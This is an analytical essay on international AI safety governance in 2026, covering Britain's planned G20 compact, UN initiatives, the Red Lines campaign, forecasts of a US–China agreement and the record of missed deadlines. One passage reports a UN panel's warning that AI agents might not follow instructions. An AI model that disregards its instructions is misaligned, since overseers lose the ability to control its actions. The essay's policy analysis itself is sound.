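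These motives justify checking the requests but not dismissing them. One check is whether a speaker has asked for something that would put him at a disadvantage. Altman said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align them, monitor them and keep them safe. The British institute wrote in its letter that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable models. Taken literally, Altman's condition would stop OpenAI from building such a model today. He has not publicly drawn that conclusion, but a regulator could draw it from the two statements.

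Elon Musk made the same point with a cartoon he posted in 2023, as Sunak began his closing remarks at Bletchley Park. In it, the assembled powers declared AI a potential catastrophe and one added, "I cannot wait to develop it first".

### Britain's plan for the G20

Burnham told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that Britain would put AI at the centre of its 2027 presidency of the G20. His wording was cautious: "We will work towards agreeing a single set of global principles and standards", according to NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027*. By 30 November the plan had a name, the Manchester Compact, and four aims, which 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out:

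- people can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- the public can be confident that AI does good, for example in medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Leaders would agree the compact at their summit on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. That is about a month before the end of the short term, so any effect on what developers do would mostly come later. Burnham conceded that the world couldn't wait until then to act, HeadTopics reported.

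ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026) reports that Burnham's model is the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis, when small working groups agreed on principles that each country then applied. The precedent is fairly encouraging. Leaders first met in Washington in November 2008, and less than five months later in London they created the Financial Stability Board to coordinate financial rules. Basel III, the main new standard for banks, followed in December 2010. Although it isn't a treaty, banks in most large economies have to hold more capital because of it.

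In 2008 the United States wanted a G20 agreement on financial regulation, and its president called the first leaders' meeting. In 2026 Washington has said it will press the G20 not to create new AI oversight bodies, and because the G20 works by consensus, US opposition could block them. Central bankers had also been writing common standards together since the 1970s, while AI safety institutes have been comparing test methods for only two years.

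People close to the British government seem aware of the problem. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* cites a Politico report of 4 December, in which an unnamed senior figure says that Britain may need something like a "coalition of the willing". Few people knew what form the compact would take. Politico expected Britain to start with private talks and avoid major steps when Britain takes over the presidency in Miami in December. The AI Security Institute is still due to publish draft standards before that meeting, which would at least give the talks a text to work from.

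A coalition would solve the consent problem by including fewer countries. If the United States and China stayed out, the agreement would look a lot like the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, with Britain added.

The plan also has a drawback at home. Britain will seek international agreement before it introduces its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Parliament could require tests for models sold in Britain without international agreement. By seeking G20 agreement first, the government lets the US and China influence when British companies and users get binding rules.

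### What the UN said it would do

The UN has kept some of its promises, including the scientific panel and annual dialogue that its members proposed in 2024 (dpa-AFX, *UN Pushing For Global Consensus On Setting The Rules For AI*). At the launch of the dialogue in September 2025, Secretary-General António Guterres said the panel would be "the world's early warning system and evidence engine" (*Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Offers Platform to Build Safe Systems*).

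That prediction has held up reasonably well. The panel warned in its preliminary report of 1 July 2026 that nobody could guarantee AI agents would follow instructions, and Hugging Face disclosed the break-in 15 days later. But the warning was general, and no government or company is known to have acted on it in time.

The United Nations Foundation's *AI Governance* (2026) concludes that consensus on AI is possible even in the current political climate, and credits informal talks in which diplomats could ask questions without political consequences. The foundation supports the UN's work, so it has reason to be optimistic. The consensus it cites was also limited, since the two bodies that UN members agreed on can't require developers to do anything.

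In Barbados on 23 November 2026, Guterres set a harder target of a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). The summit formally asked countries only to "begin discussions", dpa-AFX reported. Guterres first proposed the non-binding Global Digital Compact in 2021, and UN members adopted it three years later. At that pace, a framework first proposed in November 2026 would be ready in late 2029. Guterres plans to advise his successor to make AI a priority, according to HeadTopics' *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework*.

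### The Red Lines call

Campaigners set the earliest deadline. In September 2025, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that no AI system or user may cross, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society run the campaign. By the summer of 2026, more than 300 prominent people had supported it, including 15 Nobel and Turing prize winners and 11 former heads of state and ministers.

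Some signatories work for the companies that the limits would bind. They include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton. The Chinese developer Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, signed as an organisation, but it was among the companies that had missed the Seoul summit's deadline for a safety framework. Signing a call is therefore weak evidence of what a company will do.

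The campaign suggested a route to its deadline, and most of the steps did not happen:

| Suggested step | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| The Indian summit in February endorses first red lines | The Delhi Declaration contained broad aims |
| The UN panel publishes a brief on clear, verifiable red lines | The panel's first brief was about loss of control |
| The UN dialogue in July ends with a document listing red lines | The dialogue met, but no shared limits followed |
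| By December, a UN resolution invites negotiations, or ministers from willing countries open treaty talks | Neither is known to have happened |

The last step is to start negotiations, which is much less demanding than the campaign's headline goal of an agreement with enforcement. Even so, governments look set to miss both. The closest they have come is the Call for Control in September, which did not open talks.

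The campaigners held six workshops in five countries in six months, and say that the same six subjects came up each time: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and the safety of children. Negotiators could start with that list. But the campaign endorses no specific limits, and it's easier to agree that loss of control is unacceptable than on which test result proves that a model is too dangerous.

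The campaign also overstates its political support. Its website lists US Vice President JD Vance among leaders who have voiced support for binding international guardrails, which is hard to reconcile with his warning in Paris against excessive regulation or with his government's position since then.

Other campaigners have avoided this problem by not setting a date. Scher and colleagues have proposed a treaty to stop the development of superintelligence, which would require far more of governments than the Red Lines call, but they do not predict that anyone will sign it soon.

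### The statements compared

| Who, and when | Instrument | Date set | Consent needed | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunak, November 2023 | Declaration and voluntary testing | None | Governments and companies at the summit | Some models tested before release; control not secured |
| Guterres, September 2025 | Scientific panel | None | UN members, already given | Preliminary report and first brief published |
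| Red Lines campaign, September 2025 | Enforceable agreement | End of 2026 | In practice, the United States and China as well as others | No talks opened |
| Altman and Amodei, September 2026 | Common standards, incident reports and verification | None reported | The main AI powers | US–China channel announced; no common standards |
| Burnham, September–November 2026 | Compact, probably without legal force | November 2027 | All G20 members, or a smaller coalition | Draft standards due in December |
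| Guterres, November 2026 | Global framework with independent oversight | November 2027 | UN members | Request to begin discussions |

Unusually, support for the Paris Call has kept growing since its launch. Nine countries were on the Dutch list of 10 November. Two weeks later, according to dpa-AFX, Emmanuel Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed. Governments have joined faster than companies, even though most of the specific promises apply to companies.

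### What forecasters expect

Forecasts of an AI agreement are scarcer and weaker than forecasts of AI progress. In the most relevant one, Metaculus forecasters in June 2026 gave a 9% chance that the United States and China would agree to limit frontier AI development before 2029. About 144 volunteers, not necessarily specialists, seem to have taken part.

That estimate covers roughly two years and seven months. If the annual chance were constant, it would be about 3.6%, because 0.964 to the power of 2.58 is 0.91. At that rate, the chance of an agreement would be about 6% by the end of 2027 and 18% by the end of 2031. These figures are extrapolated from a single estimate, and forecasters might well expect the chance to rise as models become more alarming.

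Older questions show how much the wording matters. Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* asked whether the United States and China would sign such a treaty, while Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* asked whether they would be parties to one.

| Year | Both have signed (December 2024) | Both are parties (October 2024) |
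|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 35% | 20% |
| 2035 | 58% | 30% |
| 2040 | 70% | 37% |

Signing a treaty without ratifying it, as both countries did with the nuclear test ban, would normally count only for the first question. One headline could therefore give a 70% chance of an AI treaty and another 37%, even though both describe the same future. The treaty in these questions might also only monitor AI development, which is easier to accept than limiting it.

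Forecasts of a full halt come from an even smaller group. In March 2026, a prediction market listed by Mantic gave a 23% chance of a seriously enforced international moratorium on frontier AI before 2034. Few people had traded in the market, so one confident trader could have moved the price a lot.

All of these figures predate the break-in at Hugging Face and the US–China channel. They also concern treaties and limits, and don't cover whether the incident channel will work or the Manchester Compact will pass. The record of earlier promises is a better guide to those two outcomes than these figures are.

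Specialists have more often said what they want than what they expect. In 2023, Jonas Schuett and colleagues sent a survey about good practice to 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 replied. Of these, 98% agreed that leading developers should test for dangerous capabilities and accept outside audits. This shows wide agreement among those who chose to answer on what a standard should contain, but not that governments will adopt one. Oliver Guest's 2023 estimates remain the most detailed attempt by a specialist to predict whether governments will, and those estimates depend on a moment of alarm.

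### Have the pessimists done better?

The most prominent recent assessment comes from AI100, a Stanford University project that reviews AI every few years. It concluded in November 2026 that international talks on AI safety had brought no progress, according to Kommersant's *Пятилетний цикл переговоров по безопасности ИИ не принес прогресса* (2026). AI100 criticised summit declarations for having no legal force and no effect on norms, and blamed the United States and China for treating AI as a contest they must win.

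AI100 is right about legal force, and its description of the two governments matches what their leaders say. But "no progress" is an overstatement, because the Seoul summit led several companies to publish safety frameworks, which California has since made compulsory for large developers. Norms changed, though less than the summit hosts had claimed.

In Metaculus' *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement* (2023), 58 forecasters put the chance that AI companies would jointly commit to constraining AI capabilities before 2026 at 10%. In Seoul, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy models whose risks they couldn't reduce enough. Whether that counts as such a commitment depends on the exact wording, but it came closer than a 10% forecast would suggest.

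In Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing* (2024), 85 forecasters gave a 2.5% chance that one of the three companies would pause all training above a certain size for safety reasons before 2026. None did, but eight months after the deadline, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. The forecast did not rule out a later or more limited pause.

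*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, from the Washington think tank Brookings, proposes a dialogue in which each side would explain how it assesses and reduces a specific risk, and might promise to call the other if something urgent happened. The paper says this "is not a negotiation at all", though it could lead to some shared understandings short of formal commitments. This is the closest match to what Washington and Beijing have announced so far, and much less than the speakers at the Security Council asked for.

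### Do ambitious deadlines help?

The Red Lines campaigners argue that governments have to act in 2026 because waiting will leave fewer technical and political options for intervening. A deadline also gives people a reason to finish, as companies showed when they rushed out safety frameworks just before the Paris summit. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised other governments by inviting them back to Ottawa to sign a ban on landmines by December 1997, and 122 did. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty agreed in 1995 that talks on a nuclear test ban should end no later than 1996, and diplomats met that deadline too.

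The argument against deadlines is that missing one can make modest progress look like defeat. After states missed Guterres's 2026 deadline on autonomous weapons, AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) described the outcome as the latest failure to set guardrails for AI. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, praised the result but acknowledged that people could see the glass as half empty. Opponents of AI rules can cite such failures as proof that talks are pointless. A deadline also helps whoever is willing to block a text, because the other delegates may accept weaker wording at the last minute to avoid leaving without an agreement.

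Missed deadlines have not usually ended negotiations, though. Governments missed their 2009 deadline for agreeing on a climate treaty in Copenhagen, then adopted the Paris Agreement six years later. The World Health Organization's members missed their May 2024 deadline for a pandemic agreement, gave themselves another year and met the new deadline. In both cases, governments already had a mandate and a forum to continue negotiating.

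The Red Lines call has no chairman to ask for an extension when its deadline passes on 31 December, and no delegates with a draft to bring back in January. That matters more than how ambitious the date was. Burnham's date is more likely to produce a text because Britain is hosting the summit and would be embarrassed to end it without one. To avoid that embarrassment, though, Britain could accept a compact with little in it.

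The more useful deadlines for a campaign are probably ones that a few willing governments can meet by themselves. For instance, the countries that backed the Call for Control could publish their own list of capability thresholds before the Geneva summit in June 2027. They wouldn't need the United States or China for that, and if they missed the date, it would be clear who was responsible.
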